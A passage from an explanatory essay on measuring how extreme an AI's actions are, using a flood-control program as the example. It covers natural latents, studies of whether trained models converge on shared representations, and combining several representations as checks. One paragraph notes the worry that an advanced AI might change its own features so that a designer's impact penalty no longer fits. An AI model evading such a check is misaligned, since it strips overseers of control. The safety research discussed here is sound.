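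Goodman's point about shifting importance is less damaging here because the purpose is fairly stable. The people downstream want to avoid floods both this year and next. They also don't need a single ranking of all possible changes, since they could set separate limits on flooding and fish deaths without deciding how many fish are worth a hectare of farmland.

Listing the features people care about is still difficult. People may not think to mention something until they lose it, and the features they do mention may change too late to serve as a warning. For example, if the program slowly reduces the oxygen in the water, a limit on fish deaths has no effect until too many fish have died. The designer would have to add oxygen to the list because losing it kills fish, even if nobody downstream has ever thought about it. Choosing what to measure therefore requires knowing what causes the outcomes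 people care about, as well as what those outcomes are.

Concepts also vary with the tasks people perform. Traditional navigators in Micronesia's Caroline Islands follow a voyage by picturing a third island, besides the two they are sailing between, and tracking its position against the stars. Some anthropologists thought the third island was an emergency refuge, although it was sometimes imaginary. An AI that learned concepts suited to its own task might be just as hard to interpret.

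### Natural latents

This problem may be smaller than it looks if John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is true. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critique, describes the hypothesis as the claim that a wide variety of cognitive systems will converge on the same compact summaries of the world, because those summaries are useful for prediction. If they do converge, an AI may learn many of the concepts people use without anyone having to define them. *Natural Abstractions* separates this claim from the redundant information hypothesis, a mathematical account of what such summaries are.

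Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one system's concepts must be translatable into another's. A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. They call a latent variable natural over two observations, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent variable, so anyone who knows its value learns nothing more about one observation from the other.
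- Redundancy: either observation is enough on its own to determine the latent variable.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions in a gas at equilibrium. One small region of the gas is enough to estimate it very precisely, and two well-separated regions have almost nothing else in common.

Suppose Alice and Bob have different models of the same two regions of a gas, and Alice uses a natural latent variable. Bob's latent variables must account for everything that links the regions in his model. Alice's variable can be determined from either region alone, so its value is part of what links them. Bob's variables must therefore determine that value.

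Conversely, if Alice wants a guarantee that works for every latent variable Bob might use, hers must be natural. Bob could use X₁ itself, since X₁ trivially accounts for any link between X₁ and X₂. For Alice's variable to be a function of his, X₁ alone must determine it. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ alone must determine it too, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two observations, agree on how to divide the world into those observations, and each have latent variables that fully explain the link between the observations. It also allows for approximation. In one example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often in each batch. She can almost always infer the first result from the second batch,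 with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then implies that anyone who knew the coin's true bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result.

Natural latent variables don't always exist. An exact one must be a fact that each observation determines with certainty and that accounts for everything the observations have in common. No such fact exists for two river gauges whose readings are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, because neither reading determines anything about the other with certainty.

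### What natural latents would give a measure of extremity

Lindner and colleagues worried that an advanced AI might change its own features so that the designer's penalty no longer fits them. Natural latent variables could help. If the penalty uses one, and the AI's new model still meets the theorem's assumptions, the AI's variables still determine the one in the penalty. But the theorem doesn't cover how hard it is to work out the translation between them, and Wentworth and Lorell accept that agents would still have to find out which words refer to which variables.

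The theorem also doesn't provide units. If temperature is a natural latent variable, so is its logarithm, and so is a random code that gives each temperature a different label. Quantilizers can work with any of these as long as the probabilities carry over, but straight-line distance gives different results for each.

Natural latent variables aren't necessarily important ones. Suppose an engineer takes two large water samples from different parts of a well-mixed reservoir, and each contains about a million algal cells. Random variation in each count is about 0.1%, so either sample gives a precise estimate of how much algae the water holds. The engineer also sets two nets, which each catch about four fish. Random variation in these counts is about 50%, so neither catch gives a good estimate of the fish population. The amount of algae is therefore close to a natural latent variable over the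 samples, but the number of fish is far from one over the catches. A measure built only from natural latent variables could detect a small change in the algae but miss the loss of the last two female fish.

Requiring agreement on the observations brings back a form of Miller's problem. Suppose two thermometers in different places always give the same reading. Temperature is then natural over their readings. If the engineer instead records the sum and difference of the readings, the difference is always zero and carries no information about the temperature, so temperature is not natural over that pair.

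One argument for preferring some representations is that physical influences act locally, which gives a reason to keep readings from different places separate. This rules out many strange combinations, but it also counts against some reasonable descriptions. Physicists often describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's position relative to that centre, and each of these variables combines information from the whole group.

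### Whether trained models converge

Whether different systems learn the same concepts is partly an empirical question. Wentworth and Lorell argue that they converge on largely the same concepts by default. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already narrowed down the possible meanings. Researchers find many human concepts inside neural networks, and they can sometimes merge networks or graft parts of one onto another.

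*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Huh, Cheung and colleagues, is the best-known proposal that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The researchers compared networks by checking whether they placed the same items close together. Language models that were better at predicting text matched image models more closely. But the highest score was about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and the researchers left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement.

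Later tests of whether different models' representations converge have given mixed results. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues translated one text model's representations into another's without paired examples, which would be hard if the models organised texts in unrelated ways. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, found that common measures of similarity give higher scores to larger networks even when the extra similarity is spurious. After the researchers corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Items still had similar neighbours in image and text networks, but the distances between those neighbours did not match.

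Agreement between representations about which things are neighbours would help a designer refer to a concept such as "fish", but a penalty on extremity often needs distances. It also needs those distances for unusual cases, while tests of similarity between representations mostly use ordinary cases. For example, on the same unfamiliar images, Ding and colleagues' detector was nearly perfect with one image network's features and worse than guessing with another's.

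Critics also question why networks agree when they do. Today's models learn from photographs, text and code that people produced, so they may be converging on a human view of the world rather than the only sensible one. A human view would be good for a safety measure, but an AI that learned mainly from a reservoir's pressure sensors might not share it.

### Using several representations together

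A designer who can't identify the best representation could require an action to count as ordinary in several at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a related idea, which is to assign a probability to each candidate set of natural properties and average the distances. The next table applies both rules to Miller's example, with equal probabilities for the average, and adds a third outcome that is cold, dry and windy.

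| Outcome | Changes, ordinary vocabulary | Changes, Miller's vocabulary | Average | Larger count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cold, rainy, windy | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| B: cold, dry, still | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The average makes all three outcomes equally extreme. A limit of two changes in each vocabulary allows only the third outcome, which is not the smallest change in either vocabulary. The combined rule is therefore a new measure, and the designer would also have to check which outcomes it favors.

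Combining descriptions catches some disasters that a single description would miss, but it can also block harmless plans. In the earlier example, one plan cuts the fish from 100 to 1 and another cuts the algae from 1,000,000 cells to 999,000. A designer might block any plan that changes a count by more than 500 or its base-10 logarithm by more than 0.5. This rule blocks the fish plan, which changes the count by only 99 but the logarithm by 2. It also blocks the harmless algae plan, because the count changes by 1,000.

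The same trade-off appears with probability density. Flagging the 1% of river levels with the lowest density caught a flood that the same rule missed when applied to the tanh instrument's readings. Using both detectors caught the flood but raised the share of flagged levels to about 1.8%, and the additional levels were all ordinary.

Using more descriptions produces more false alarms, as using more features does. If ten descriptions each flag 1% of the operators' own days, together they flag between 1% and 10%, depending on how much the flagged days overlap. To guarantee a total of no more than 1%, the designer could let each description flag only 0.1%, but every test would then be less sensitive, including the one that would have revealed the disaster.

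Extra descriptions help most when they contain different information. If nobody counts the fish, taking logarithms of the river level, the energy output and the algae won't reveal that the fish are dying. Ten image networks trained on similar photographs may also miss the same kinds of change, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence that an action is safe.

The designer can't include every possible description. Le Lan and Dinh showed that a suitable change of variables can give an ordinary point an unusually low density, so a rule that covered all such changes would forbid everything. Someone still has to choose the list, but this is easier than choosing the single best representation, because each kind of disaster only has to look unusual under at least one description on the list. The designer doesn't need to know in advance which one that will be.

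The rule is most restrictive in emergencies. Before a record storm, opening the gate early might be unlike anything in the operators' records, while leaving it closed would let the river reach a level they have never seen. If each option fails at least one test, the program needs another way to decide, such as handing control to the operators. The designer could instead judge each option against the others available that day, but this would require a new reference distribution for conditions that the records don't cover.
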